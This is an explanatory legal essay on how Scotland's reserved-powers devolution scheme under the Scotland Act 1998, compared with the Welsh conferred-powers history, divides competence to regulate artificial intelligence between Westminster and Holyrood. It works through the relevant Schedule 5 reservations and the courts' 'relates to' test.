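# Scotland's reserved and devolved powers as a model for dividing AI regulation between national and regional legislatures

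## How does the Scottish reserved list work, and why was it chosen?

Devolution is the transfer of power from a central parliament and government to regional ones. Since 1999, Scotland has had two legislatures. The UK Parliament at Westminster, in London, makes law for the whole United Kingdom. The Scottish Parliament at Holyrood, in Edinburgh, makes law for Scotland alone, on subjects such as health, education, housing, policing and the courts. The *Scotland Act 1998*, a statute of the UK Parliament, divides power between them by listing the matters that Westminster keeps, called reserved matters. Any subject not on the list is devolved, and Holyrood may legislate on it.

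The reserved list dates from 1998 and does not include artificial intelligence. It does include data protection, product safety, services to consumers, telecommunications and internet services, and most laws about AI would touch at least one of these. Any country with regional legislatures has to decide which legislature controls AI when the people who divided the powers did not have it in mind, and Scotland is a working example of this problem. Much of the answer there depends on how the list is built.

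### The limits on Holyrood

The UK has no single written constitution, and Westminster's authority does not come from any statute. Holyrood's does. Section 28 of the Scotland Act gives it a general power to make laws, and McCorkindale et al. (2017), in *The courts, devolution and constitutional review*, describe that power as plenary, meaning complete except where the Act sets a limit. Section 29 sets the limits. The space inside them is Holyrood's legislative competence, and a provision outside it "is not law". That happens if the provision:

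- would form part of the law of somewhere other than Scotland, or would create or remove functions that someone exercises outside Scotland;
- relates to a reserved matter, as listed in Schedule 5;
- breaches the restrictions in Schedule 4, which mainly protect certain statutes from change;
- conflicts with Convention rights, the human rights that UK courts enforce under the European Convention on Human Rights;
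- would remove the Lord Advocate, Scotland's senior law officer, as head of criminal prosecution and of the investigation of deaths.

Arguments about AI mostly concern the second limit, whether a provision "relates to" a reserved matter. That depends on the provision's purpose, having regard to its effect in all the circumstances. The section applies only "so far as" a provision goes beyond competence, so one invalid clause does not invalidate a whole Act. If Holyrood passed a statute on AI in hospitals and one section went beyond competence by regulating data protection, a court could strike out that section and leave the rest in force.

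The member who introduces a bill must state that it is within the Scottish Parliament's powers, and the Presiding Officer, who chairs the Parliament, must give a separate view. After Parliament passes the bill, the Lord Advocate and the UK Government's Advocate General for Scotland and Attorney General each have four weeks to refer it to the UK Supreme Court. If any of them does, the bill cannot receive Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, until the court has dealt with the reference. A person affected by an Act can also challenge it later in ordinary litigation.

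### What the list contains

Schedule 5 has two main parts. The first lists general reservations: aspects of the constitution (the Crown, the Union of Scotland and England, the UK Parliament), the registration and funding of political parties, foreign affairs, the civil service, defence and treason. The second lists specific reservations under eleven Heads: financial and economic matters, home affairs, trade and industry, energy, transport, social security, regulation of the professions, employment, health and medicines, media and culture, and a miscellaneous group.

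The titles of these Heads are broader than the reservations under them. McKay points out in *how devolution works*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament, that a specific reservation usually covers elements of a policy area and not the whole of it. The "Home affairs" Head, for example, reserves thirteen narrower matters, including the misuse of drugs, data protection, firearms, immigration, national security and extradition. Policing and criminal justice are largely devolved, though the title might suggest otherwise.

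Schedule 5 of the *Scotland Act 1998* defines reserved matters in different ways. Some entries just name a subject, such as "Extradition". Others reserve the "subject-matter" of a named statute, as the data protection entry does with the Data Protection Act 1998, which ties the reservation to what that statute covered. Many entries also have exceptions that leave part of the subject devolved. Westminster keeps firearms, except for the regulation of air weapons. It keeps betting and gaming, except for the number of gaming machines charging more than £10 a play that certain betting premises may have.

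An exception to a reservation applies only within its own entry, which matters for subjects that span several entries. In 2016 Westminster wanted to let Holyrood provide consumer advocacy and advice, a fairly small function. The drafters had to insert the same exception six times, because goods and services, product safety, weights and measures, post, electricity and gas each had a separate entry. AI spans at least as many entries, so a Scottish AI rule that fits an exception to one reservation may still fall under another.

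The Act does not specifically grant Holyrood power over health, schools or housing. Holyrood can legislate on these subjects because the list of reserved matters either leaves them out or covers only part of them, as the Head on health and medicines does.

A bill that complies with Schedule 5 can still breach Schedule 4, which protects certain statutes from modification by Holyrood. These include most of the Scotland Act and the UK Internal Market Act 2020, which governs trade between the parts of the UK. Schedule 4 also bars changes to the law on reserved matters, apart from limited incidental ones. The Supreme Court has read "modify" widely. The leading example is its 2018 decision on the Continuity Bill, a Scottish bill about EU law after Brexit. According to Irish Legal News' *Consent clause in Scottish Parliament’s ‘Brexit Bill’ is ultra vires*, the court held that a later law modifies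 an earlier one if it implicitly amends, disapplies or repeals any part of it. A bill can therefore breach Schedule 4 without mentioning a protected statute.

### Why this is not a federal division

Only Westminster may legislate on reserved matters, but both parliaments may legislate on devolved ones. Under section 28(7) of the *Scotland Act 1998*, Holyrood's power to make laws "does not affect the power" of the UK Parliament to make laws for Scotland, and the subsection contains no exception for devolved subjects. Westminster could therefore pass a valid statute on AI in Scottish schools. In a federation such as Canada or the United States, by contrast, a constitution binds the national legislature as well as the regional ones, and the national legislature cannot redraw the boundary between them with an ordinary law.

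The limits on Westminster are mostly political. Section 28(8), which the UK Parliament added in 2016, recognises the Sewel Convention, the practice that Westminster will "not normally" legislate on devolved matters without Holyrood's consent. Section 63A, added at the same time, declares the Scottish Parliament permanent and rules out abolishing it without a referendum in Scotland. Both sections are part of an ordinary UK statute and, as McKay puts it, the UK Parliament can still make or unmake any law, including laws about Scotland.

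For years most lawyers saw section 28(7) as a symbolic reminder that Westminster can still make laws for Scotland. A University of Glasgow report on recent case law describes how the Supreme Court came to treat it as a legal limit, under which Holyrood cannot make laws inconsistent with Westminster's "unqualified" legislative power. In the Continuity Bill case, one clause would have made some regulations by UK ministers ineffective in Scotland unless Scottish ministers consented. The court treated the clause as an attempt to modify section 28(7), which Schedule 4 protects. The court considered the subsection again in 2021, in a case about two Scottish bills to bring international treaties into Scots law. Lord Reed, the court's President, accepted that Holyrood has plenary powers within its limits, but added that "it does not enjoy the sovereignty of the Crown in Parliament", as reported in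 Scottish Legal News' *Provisions of Scottish bills outside Holyrood’s legislative competence*.

Jamieson (2024), in *Altering the Effect of Section 28(7) of the Scotland Act 1998*, argues that this reading has caused enough trouble that Westminster should amend, repeal or qualify the subsection. His complaint is understandable, since the subsection looks like a simple saving clause but now limits what a Scottish Act may do even on a wholly devolved subject. Holyrood can write an AI rule for Scottish hospitals, for example, but it cannot require a UK Act on the same subject to give way to that rule, or require UK ministers to get Scottish consent before they override it.

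### Reserved powers against conferred powers

A reserved-powers model lists the powers the centre keeps and leaves the rest to the region, while a conferred-powers model lists the powers the region receives and leaves the rest to the centre. Authority over the unlisted subjects is called the residual power.

The choice between reserved and conferred powers matters because no list covers every subject. If the lists were complete, both models could divide powers in the same way. When a new technology fits no existing entry, a region under the reserved powers model can regulate it immediately, and the central government has to act if it wants the subject for itself. Under the conferred powers model, the region has to wait for the central government to grant it the power.

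However, the default applies only when no entry on the list covers the new subject, and broad entries cover a lot. A conferred list containing "health" would give the region power over medical AI even if nobody had planned it. Similarly, a reserved list containing "internet services" may give the centre power over much of AI. It seems best to consider both whether a list confers or reserves powers and how broad its entries are.

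The UK has legislated for both models in Scotland. The Scotland Act 1978 came first and provided for a Scottish Assembly with granted powers. Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 18 July 1978* (1978), part of the official record of parliamentary debates, contains more than 34,000 words of debate from that day on Schedule 10 of the bill, headed "Matters within legislative competence of Assembly". The bill became law on 31 July but never took effect. It needed the support of 40% of the whole Scottish electorate in a referendum. According to the Scottish Parliament's *The path to devolution*, 52% of those who voted on 1 March 1979 backed it, but they made up only 33% of the electorate, and Parliament repealed the Act that June.

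The Labour government elected in 1997 switched from listing devolved powers to listing reserved ones. Presenting the White Paper *Scotland's Parliament* to the Commons on 24 July 1997, Donald Dewar, the Secretary of State for Scotland, said the legislation "will define reserved matters, not devolved matters" (Hansard, 1997). He also promised that, unlike under the 1978 plan, the new body would take over all the work of the Scottish Office, the UK department that then ran Scottish affairs.

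In January 1998, while the Scotland Bill was going through Parliament, the government set out its reasons more fully in a confidential paper, *The United Kingdom Government's Proposals for Decentralised Government in Great Britain*. Listing only the reserved powers would help to reduce future disputes about vires (whether a body has the legal power to do what it did). It might also reduce the need for further Westminster legislation to settle who was responsible for "new matters which cannot be foreseen now". This second reason is the closest the paper comes to addressing something like AI. The government expected new subjects to appear and chose a design in which they would go to Holyrood without further legislation.

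The same paper gives a mostly practical reason why Wales got the opposite arrangement. The government had promised to transfer the Secretary of State for Wales's existing powers to a new Welsh Assembly, so the natural way to write the law was to list those powers.

Both reasons were cautiously worded predictions. The 1978 scheme never ran, so nobody had seen a conferred list cause trouble in Scotland. Under the reserved list, private parties still took challenges to Scottish legislation as far as the Supreme Court, in *Martin v Most* (2010) and *Imperial Tobacco v Lord Advocate* (2012). But the law officers referred no Scottish bill to the court until the Continuity Bill in 2018, nearly two decades after Holyrood opened. The record on updating is mixed. With a reserved list, the national legislature doesn't have to legislate when a wholly new subject appears, but existing entries still need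 maintaining, especially those that refer to a particular statute. The original entry on postal services needed replacing by December 2000 because Westminster had passed a new Postal Services Act that year.

### What happened in Wales

Wales gives a better test of a conferred list, because its list did operate. Its first Assembly, under the Government of Wales Act 1998, could make only secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. In 2004 an official commission under Lord Richard recommended the Scottish model, but the government of the day declined to adopt it. The Government of Wales Act 2006 let the Assembly make something closer to primary legislation, but at first only on specific matters added one at a time by order. These grants could be very narrow. One in 2009 covered only the red meat industry, and only for purposes such as improving its efficiency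 or marketing. After a referendum in March 2011, the Assembly could pass full Acts in the areas set out in a new list, Schedule 7, which had twenty headings with subjects and exceptions under each.

A dispute over farm wages exposed the gap in the Welsh list. In 2013 Westminster abolished the Agricultural Wages Board, which had set minimum pay for farm workers in England and Wales. The Welsh Government wanted to keep such a system, and in July 2013 the Assembly passed the Agricultural Sector (Wales) Bill to create one. The Attorney General referred the bill to the Supreme Court on behalf of the UK Government, arguing that it was really about employment and industrial relations, which the Welsh list did not grant. The Welsh Government answered that it was about agriculture, which the list did grant. The 2006 Act did not mention employment in general, either as a granted subject or as an exception.

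Reed and Thomas (2014) wrote the judgment in *Agricultural Sector (Wales) Bill* for a unanimous court of five, which ruled for the Assembly. They took "agriculture" to mean the whole industry, not just the cultivation of soil and the rearing of animals. They accepted that one could reasonably classify the bill either way. Under the Act, however, a bill only had to relate fairly and realistically to a listed subject and fall outside the exceptions. It "does not matter", they held, that such a bill might also relate to a subject that had not been devolved. They said the Attorney General's approach would have had the court add an exception that Parliament had not written, and would have made the scheme uncertain, unstable and unworkable.

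So under a conferred list, an unlisted subject stays with the centre when it stands alone, but the region can reach it through any listed subject that overlaps with it. The 2006 Act would probably have let the Assembly regulate AI on farms or in hospitals, unless an exception applied, such as one for product safety. The Assembly would have struggled to pass a general AI statute, because no listed subject was an obvious basis for one. Scotland's list does roughly the reverse. Holyrood needs no listed subject, so a general AI statute is within its competence by default. But any provision that relates to a reserved matter is outside competence, even if it also fits within health or education. The drafters of the Scottish Act had dealt with farm wages directly. Schedule 5 reserves employment and industrial relations, with an exception for the subject-matter of Scotland's own agricultural wages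 statute.

Reed and Thomas thought the same problem would rarely recur, since the Welsh list already had many exceptions. Politicians in Wales were more concerned. Butler (2014), in *Statement by the National Assembly's Presiding Officer*, welcomed the ruling but pointed out that three Assembly bills had gone to the Supreme Court in the previous two years. By then the Silk Commission, which the UK Government had set up to review Welsh devolution, had recommended a reserved list. *A Lasting Devolution Settlement for Wales?* (Senedd Research, 2015), from the Welsh legislature's research service, explains that the commission expected clear reservations to make the limits of the Assembly's powers easier to see and let it legislate with confidence. The change would also bring Wales into line with Scotland and Northern Ireland. The same article notes that some legal experts urged caution.

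Westminster made the change in the Wales Act 2017, and the new model took effect in April 2018. Critics objected to the length of the list. Under this model the region can legislate only on what the list leaves out, so each added entry reduces its powers and creates another boundary to argue about. Scotland's list was drafted on the assumption that a broad range of functions would move to Edinburgh. In Wales, UK departments had run policing, the courts and much else for England and Wales together, and the new list reserved most of that. It also reserved employment and industrial relations in general terms, which closed the gap that had let the farm wages bill through. A country that adopted the Scottish model with a long enough list could end up close to a conferred-powers settlement in practice.

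### How the list changes

Westminster can amend Schedule 5 by passing an Act, and has done so on a large scale twice. The Scotland Act 2012, which followed the Calman Commission's review of the first decade of devolution, gave Holyrood powers over a Scottish rate of income tax, taxes on land transactions and landfill, and the regulation of air weapons. The Scotland Act 2016, which followed the September 2014 independence referendum and the cross-party Smith Commission, devolved further powers, including much of the law on Scottish elections, the licensing of onshore oil and gas, and the policing of railways. A Holyrood committee that examined the Smith proposals saw a shift from largely separate powers to shared ones. This seems right, because many of the 2016 changes devolve part of a subject that otherwise stays reserved.

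Westminster can also add to the reserved list. The UK Internal Market Act 2020 added a reservation on subsidies that distort competition or harm other businesses. Westminster could add "artificial intelligence" in the same way. It would not legally need Holyrood's agreement, although under the Sewel Convention it would ask for it.

The other route does need agreement. Section 30 of the Act allows changes to Schedules 4 and 5 by Order in Council, which is legislation the monarch makes on ministers' advice at a Privy Council meeting. Either government may propose an order. As McKay explains, the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish Parliament must each approve it by resolution first. An order can widen or narrow Holyrood's competence, permanently or for a time. The best-known one, in 2013, temporarily let Holyrood legislate for the independence referendum.

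Most section 30 orders are far more modest. One in 2002 let Holyrood authorise railways that start, end and remain in Scotland, and one in 2015 let it regulate which types of vehicle may carry children to school. A 1999 order instead added a reservation, on public access to information held by UK public bodies. If both governments agreed on who should do what on AI, small technical changes like these would probably be enough. The negotiation is usually the slow part, because ministers on both sides have to settle the scope and wording before either parliament votes.

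Since 2012, under section 30(6) of the Act, a Scottish provision that was within competence when Holyrood passed it does not lose effect merely because the reserved list later grows to cover its subject, unless an enactment provides otherwise. If Holyrood passed a valid AI law and Westminster then reserved AI, the Scottish law would stay in force until Westminster separately displaced it, but Holyrood would generally lose the power to amend it.

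## Where does AI fall on a list that does not mention it?

Three parts of Schedule 5 matter most for AI. Section B2 reserves data protection, which it defines by pointing to the Data Protection Act 1998 and to Directive 95/46/EC, the EU's data protection law of 1995. Sections C7 and C8 reserve consumer protection and the standards, safety and liability of products. Section C10 reserves telecommunications, internet services and electronic encryption. (A "Section" with a capital letter is one entry on the list, numbered within its lettered Head.)

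Some of this wording refers to repealed laws. In May 2018 the EU replaced the Directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK replaced the 1998 Act with a new Data Protection Act. One line of C8 refers to EU product rules as they stood just before the end of 2020, and C10 does not define "internet services". How well each entry applies to AI depends largely on its drafting technique.

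### Subjects, statutes and bodies

Entries that only name a subject, such as "Internet services", are not tied to a date. Courts normally apply the words to whatever they describe at the time of the dispute, so the reservation grows with the subject. An entry can also reserve a matter before there is any legislation on it. The equal opportunities entry named age and sexual orientation, although the UK had no domestic legislation on either kind of discrimination when Westminster wrote the list, according to the official explanatory notes on *Schedule 5*. The drawback is that the limits of such entries are vague, because there is no text to check a doubtful case against.

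Under paragraph 5(1) of Part III of the Schedule, an entry that points to a statute refers to the version in force on the "principal appointed day", 1 July 1999, when Holyrood took up its powers. The reservation stays the same if Westminster later amends or repeals the statute, so the 2018 repeal of the Data Protection Act neither devolved data protection nor updated the reservation. Westminster therefore cannot enlarge such a reservation just by adding AI clauses to the named statute. The reservation covers a new technology only if the technology falls within what the statute was about in 1999.

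A few entries have their own dates. The exceptions on equality, for example, use the Equality Act 2010 as it stood in May 2016. C7 refers to package travel regulations made in 2018 but does not expressly exempt them from the 1999 rule. Read literally, it reserves whatever those regulations covered in 1999, when they did not yet exist.

The drafters also reserved some bodies by name, such as the BBC. This kind of reservation still applies when the body deals with a new technology, but it covers only the body's constitution and functions. Whether the wider subject is reserved depends on other entries.

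Some entries combine a general description with named statutes. H1 reserves "employment rights and duties and industrial relations, including the subject-matter of" eight statutes. The word "including" makes the statutes examples, so their age matters much less than it does in B2, which relies only on the two named laws.

### Personal data and automated decisions

Section 12 of the 1998 Act is the closest thing to an AI rule in the named laws. It let a person require an organisation in writing not to take decisions that significantly affected them solely by automatic processing of their personal data. It covered decisions that evaluated the person, for example their performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. If the person had not sent such a request and the organisation took such a decision, it had to tell them, and they then had 21 days to ask it to reconsider. Article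 15 of the Directive, as written, went further by requiring states to give everyone a right not to be subject to such decisions, with some exceptions.

The official notes on *Head B* list limits on fully automated decision-making among the Directive's requirements. They also explain that B2 names the Directive as well as the Act because the Directive left some choices to member states, and the UK had made its own choices in the 1998 Act. By naming both, the drafters reserved everything the Directive covered, not just the UK's version of it.

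A Scottish law meant to give people a human review of automated decisions about them would therefore fall close to the centre of B2. Westminster has since rewritten the old right, and *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026-31* (Gibson, Macfie and Tariq, 2026) describes the current version, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as giving people rights to information and human review when a significant automated decision affects them. But the boundary of Holyrood's power still depends on the 1998 and 1995 texts, so anyone drafting a Scottish bill has to consult those texts to see what is reserved and the current law to see what applies.

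Newer data rights are harder to place. The GDPR introduced a right to data portability, which lets people take their data from one service to another, and a duty to assess the impact of high-risk processing. Neither was in the 1998 Act. "Subject-matter" could mean the field that the Act regulated, which was the obtaining, holding, use and disclosure of personal data, or it could mean only the particular rights and duties in the Act, in which case Holyrood could legislate on anything added later. The broader reading seems much more likely to be right, because the drafters wrote "subject-matter" rather than "provisions", and the narrow reading would have left more of data protection law outside the reservation each time Westminster modernised it.

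If so, the 1999 date matters mainly for data that is not personal. The 1998 Act protected living people who could be identified from the data. It did not cover data about companies, dead people or machines, or properly anonymised data. AI developers use all of these, and B2 does not obviously stop Holyrood from making rules about them. Nor does it obviously stop Holyrood from regulating automated decisions about businesses, such as an AI system's scoring of bids for a public contract.

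B2 also affects devolved services. The 1998 Act covered "accessible records", which included certain health, education, housing and social work records. An AI tool in a Scottish hospital or school will usually process some of these. Not every rule about such a tool is reserved, because the purpose test still applies. In *Christian Institute* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a Scottish scheme for sharing information about children did not relate to B2. But B2 is likely to be the first ground for challenging a Scottish AI law.

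### Products, consumer services and medical devices

C7 and C8 both exist to keep a single UK market. According to the notes on *Schedule 5*, C7 aims for a common UK system with a level playing field for consumers and business, and C8 has a similar purpose. Together they cover most rules a government might want to impose on AI as something people buy.

C8 reserves "product safety and liability" and "product labelling". An AI toy or a home robot is plainly a product. AI supplied only as software is a less certain case, because Schedule 5 does not define "product". The main UK statute on product liability, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, defines a product as goods or electricity, which fits a chatbot in a web browser poorly.

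For consumers, it hardly matters whether a public chatbot is a product or a service, since C7 reserves the "safety of, and liability for, services supplied to consumers" and the chatbot's safety is therefore reserved either way. C7 also reserves the regulation of sales to consumers and of misleading advertising, which would cover a company that exaggerated what its AI could do.

The gap is in AI that businesses and public bodies buy. A council might, for example, pay for access to a system that runs on the supplier's computers and ranks families by risk. The council is not a consumer in the ordinary sense, and the system may not be a product, so a Scottish rule on the safety of such systems might fall outside both entries. The families are not obviously consumers either, nor are NHS patients or school pupils. Contract law has a similar gap. Much of the UK law on the sale of goods and services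 goes beyond consumer protection, and according to the notes Holyrood may legislate on these wider matters. On that basis, it could set terms for AI contracts between businesses.

C8 also reserves the subject-matter of "technical standards and requirements in relation to products" that an EU obligation required immediately before "IP completion day", the end of the Brexit transition period on 31 December 2020. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024, so its standards fall outside this reservation. Holyrood still can't freely copy them, because many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI are product safety rules, and C8's general reservation of product safety has no cut-off date. C8 also reserves the accreditation of bodies that certify products against technical standards. Holyrood might want independent auditors to certify AI systems, as the EU Act requires for some of them, but this reservation could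 stop it from deciding who is fit to do so.

Schedule 5 is less clear about medical devices than official statements suggest. Heikkinen (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare in Scotland*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament, states that the regulation of medical devices is reserved, including AI and software that count as devices. Yet no Section of Schedule 5 mentions medical devices. Section J4 seems the most likely to include them, but it covers the subject-matter of statutes on medicines, poisons and biological standards, and the prices of medical supplies for the health service. The notes on J4 do not mention devices either.

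C8 is the better candidate. UK medical device law is mainly regulations made in 2002 to implement EU directives, so at the end of 2020 it was in force because of an EU obligation. By then the definition of a device included software made for diagnosis or treatment. The part of C8 about EU obligations therefore seems to cover diagnostic AI, even if software alone is not a "product" for other purposes.

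The two governments recently had to consider this over a Holyrood bill on assisted dying. SPICe Spotlight's *Orders made under section 30 and section 104 of the Scotland Act* (2026), from the Scottish Parliament's research service, records their agreement that a section 30 order would have to deal with the substances and devices involved. The clerk's note on the order, the Scottish Parliament's *The Scotland Act 1998 (Modification of Schedule 5) Order 2026* (2026), quotes Scotland's health secretary as saying that medical devices "may relate to" both C8 and J4. So even ministers who thought an order necessary did not commit to one entry.

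The order added a paragraph 4A to Part III. The House of Commons Scottish Affairs Committee's *Draft Scotland Act 1998 (Modification of Schedule 5) Order 2026* (2026) describes this paragraph as narrow and time-limited. It applied only to an Act resulting from a bill that Holyrood passed by 7 May 2026, and it did not change the position of AI devices. The order is still useful evidence of how the governments behave, because they changed the list instead of leaving a court to decide what it meant.

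Many hospital AI tools are not medical devices, and Heikkinen treats the decision to adopt AI in the health service as largely devolved. In May 2024, for example, the Scottish Government announced £1.2 million to introduce theatre-scheduling software across the country. The reservation covers whether a diagnostic tool may go on the market, but whether a Scottish hospital uses it, and with what supervision, is mainly a question about health services.

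### Internet services

C10 is the reservation most likely to cover AI as a whole. It lists "Internet services" as a separate item but doesn't define the term. In 1998 most people would have taken it to mean dial-up access, email and websites. The notes on *Schedule 5* extend the reservation much further, to "all such services provided by electronic means at a distance".

Most people now use AI this way, by sending requests over the internet to a model in a data centre. If the notes are right, and if delivery over the internet is enough to make a tool an internet service, then chatbots, exam-marking systems and cloud-based diagnostic tools all qualify, and Holyrood could do very little about AI.

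There are good reasons to doubt this. The notes help explain the Act but are not part of it, and they describe what an internet service is but don't show that every rule affecting one relates to the reservation. The phrase also appears under the title "Telecommunications and wireless telegraphy", beside encryption and radio interference, which suggests the drafters had communications infrastructure in mind. The wide reading would also have odd results. Medical consultations, university courses and benefit applications have moved online, and nobody argues that this has made health, education and devolved benefits reserved.

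The narrowest reading, which limits the phrase to internet access and hosting, would add little to "telecommunications", which C10 already reserves. The notes expressly describe internet services as going beyond ordinary telecommunications. Westminster has also used the phrase broadly since then. The Online Safety Act 2023 defines an internet service as one made available by means of the internet. That definition cannot settle the meaning of a phrase from 1998, but a court might consider it.

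A middle reading of C10 seems best. It would reserve rules aimed at online services themselves, including duties on a company that offers a chatbot to the public. Rules about marking exams or treating patients would not become reserved just because the software ran elsewhere. This reading fits the purpose test but is not explicit in the Act, so a lawyer advising the Scottish Government would have to treat C10 as a real risk for any broad AI bill.

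Some AI activity, such as training a model on a company's own computers, falls outside C10 on almost any reading because it is not a service to anyone. If Holyrood wanted to regulate training, the obstacles would be other entries: B2 if the data were personal, C4 if the dispute were about copyright, or C8 if the aim were the safety of the finished product.

### Equality, work and the remaining entries

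L2 reserves equal opportunities, which it defines as the prevention, elimination or regulation of discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, disability, age and "other personal attributes". A general ban on biased AI in lending or hiring would fall within it. AI systems often discriminate through stand-ins, such as a postcode that tracks ethnicity, and L2 may not cover every rule against them. It clearly covers a ban on using postcodes that is meant to prevent racial bias. It less clearly covers one meant to protect people in poor areas, because a postcode may not be a personal attribute.

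The exceptions to L2 are unusually broad. Holyrood may encourage equal opportunities by means other than prohibition or regulation. Since 2016 it has also been able to legislate on equal opportunities in the devolved functions of Scottish public authorities, as long as it does not modify the Equality Act. It can supplement the Act, for instance by requiring action that the Act does not prohibit. This lets it set rules on bias in AI used by councils, health boards and the police, but not by private firms in general.

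The employment reservation, H1, has no comparable exception. Rules on AI that hires, monitors or dismisses staff would almost certainly concern "employment rights and duties". It is less clear whether H1 covers self-employed people who get their work through an app, since they may not have employment rights. H2 separately reserves health and safety at work, but gives "work" the meaning it had on 1 July 1999.

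Entry E1, on road transport, defines what is reserved mostly by reference to statutes. One is the Road Traffic Act 1988, which covers matters such as driving offences, driver licensing and the construction of vehicles. Parliament wrote that Act for vehicles with human drivers, but a self-driving car is still a motor vehicle, so rules on its construction and on who is responsible for it on the road are very probably reserved. E1 makes exceptions for parking and the offence of ignoring traffic signs, and it reserves the licensing of bus operators but does not mention taxis. A Scottish rule on where robotaxis may park or how councils license them therefore has a better chance of being within devolved powers than one on how they drive.

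C4 reserves intellectual property and excepts only plant varieties, so the use of copyright works to train AI is a matter for Westminster. A law against copying someone's voice or face with AI is harder to classify. It would look like intellectual property if it created a right that people could own and license, but more like Scots private or criminal law, which is largely devolved, if it treated the copying as a civil wrong or a crime.

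A3 reserves financial services, including banking and insurance, and C7 adds the subject-matter of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. AI that prices insurance or scores loan applicants falls within these reservations, so Holyrood has no obvious room to regulate it.

B8 reserves national security and the interception of communications, and the notes on *Head B* include the UK's economic well-being in national security. Rules on AI for spying or counter-terrorism belong here. If a government limited the most powerful models because someone might use them to build biological weapons, both B8 and L3, which reserves weapons of mass destruction, would be relevant. B8 does not cover police surveillance that does not interfere with property, so it does not stop Holyrood from regulating police use of facial recognition in the street. B2 still applies to that use, however, because a facial image is personal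 data.

### Bodies that Holyrood cannot direct

Even where Holyrood can make an AI rule, it may not be able to choose who enforces it. Paragraph 3 of Part III of the *Scotland Act 1998* protects certain "reserved bodies". Holyrood cannot change their constitution or funding, add or remove functions, or give another body functions specifically over them. Reserved bodies include two regulators that matter for AI, Ofcom (the Office of Communications), which enforces online safety law, and the equality regulator, which the Act calls the Commission for Equality and Human Rights. The Bank of England, the BBC, the Health and Safety Executive and the main UK research funder, UK Research and Innovation, are also reserved bodies.

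This matters most for equality. Holyrood can require Scottish public authorities to check their AI for bias, but it cannot give the equality regulator a duty to inspect the results. The restriction seems to have been deliberate. According to the notes on *Schedule 5*, the exceptions to L2 had left it unclear whether Holyrood could give work to the equality bodies of the time, and paragraph 3 removed the doubt. Westminster did something similar in the Scotland Act 2016, where the section that devolved consumer advocacy also added Ofcom and the energy regulator to the list.

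Neither the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, nor the Financial Conduct Authority is on the list. But their subjects are reserved, so most attempts by Holyrood to give them new AI duties would fail. In practice, a Scottish AI law would need a Scottish enforcer. Holyrood can create one, or use councils and other Scottish authorities, whose constitution and general functions it controls even when some of their work concerns reserved matters.

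### Is AI regulation reserved?

Scottish ministers have often given the impression that AI regulation is reserved. In a 2023 Holyrood debate reported by FutureScot, a technology news site, the innovation minister Richard Lochhead said that most of the levers were with the UK Government. He listed data protection, consumer protection, equality, human rights, employment, medical devices, telecommunications, financial services and self-driving cars as reserved. The article went further and reported that the Scottish Parliament had no jurisdiction over AI regulation. In another debate in October 2024, Lochhead said that "most of AI regulation remains within the remit of the UK Government" (Villegas, 2024, *MSPs call for AI regulation 'before it's too late'*).

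The list of levers is mostly accurate, since nearly every item matches an entry in Schedule 5. These are also the laws that private AI companies deal with most. The exception is human rights, which no entry reserves. The reservation of international relations expressly excludes observing and implementing obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. Schedule 4 prevents Holyrood from modifying the Human Rights Act 1998, but that restriction applies to one statute. Equality is also only partly reserved, because there are exceptions for public authorities.

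Holyrood does have jurisdiction over AI regulation. No entry in the Schedule names AI, so AI as such is devolved, and only particular rules about it can fall outside competence. The word "most" in the 2024 statement fits existing AI regulation better, since much of that is data, product and consumer law, but it is a poor guide to what Holyrood could enact for schools, hospitals, the police or the courts. Ministers also have more freedom to spend than to regulate. Under paragraph 4 of Part III, the Schedule does not reserve financial assistance to businesses for economic development, so Holyrood can authorise grants to an AI company whose products it cannot regulate.

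The Scottish Government has since become more careful. *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* (2026) refers to specific sectors where Scotland "may have greater latitude around regulation", which is closer to the text of Schedule 5. In it, the government promises, by 2027, a review of whether devolved areas need extra safeguards and a report on the scope for AI regulation in Scotland. The government had therefore not yet published its own account of which AI rules Holyrood can make, more than 25 years after devolution and five years after its first AI strategy.

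The table lists the main entries, the AI rules each one probably covers, and the points where the entry's wording is open to argument.

| Reservation | Wording and date | AI rules it probably covers | Doubtful edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 Data protection | Subject-matter of the 1998 Act (as at 1 July 1999) and the 1995 Directive | Human review of automated decisions; use of personal data in training | Anonymised data; data about companies or the dead |
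| C7 Consumer protection | Names subjects, plus listed statutes | Safety of public chatbots; misleading claims about AI | Whether patients, pupils and tenants are "consumers" |
| C8 Products | Names subjects, plus EU-derived standards as at the end of 2020 | Safety of AI devices and robots; medical AI | Software supplied as a service to a business or council |
| C10 Internet services | Names the subject; no definition or date | Duties on online AI services as such | Devolved services that use cloud-based AI |
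| L2 Equal opportunities | Names the subject, with a definition | Bans on biased AI in private firms | Bias through stand-ins such as postcodes |
| H1 Employment | Names the subject, with statutes as examples | AI in hiring, monitoring and dismissal | Self-employed app workers |
| E1 Road transport | Mostly the subject-matter of statutes as at 1 July 1999 | Construction and driving of automated vehicles | Parking and taxi licensing |
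| C4 Intellectual property | Names the subject | Copyright in training data | Protection of a person's voice or face |
| A3 Financial services | Names the subject | AI in lending, insurance and investment | Few |
| B8 National security | Names the subject, with exceptions for police surveillance | AI for intelligence and counter-terrorism | General safety limits on powerful models |

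## How do courts decide whether a Scottish law strays into a reserved matter?

Many Scottish laws touch a reserved matter without breaking any rule. Section 29 of the Scotland Act bars a provision only if it "relates to" one, and the courts have given that phrase a fairly narrow meaning. Anyone who wants to check a Scottish provision, on AI or anything else, can work through six questions:

1. What does the reservation cover?
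2. What is the provision's purpose, judging from its text, its background and its effects?
3. Does the provision have more than a loose or consequential connection with the reservation?
4. If not, does it change Scots private or criminal law as it applies to reserved matters, and if so, is the aim to keep that law consistent?
5. Does it modify the law on reserved matters, or another law that Schedule 4 protects?
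6. Does it respect Convention rights?

The Supreme Court reads the Scotland Act like any other statute, without favouring either parliament, because it thinks a constant and predictable reading is the best way to keep the system workable. The law professor Adam Tomkins, writing on the UKSC Blog, contrasts this approach with a 2002 case in which the House of Lords said that judges should read Northern Ireland's devolution statute "purposively and generously". The Supreme Court has described the Scottish settlement as generous within its limits, but it does not presume that a Scottish Act is valid.

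### What the reservation covers

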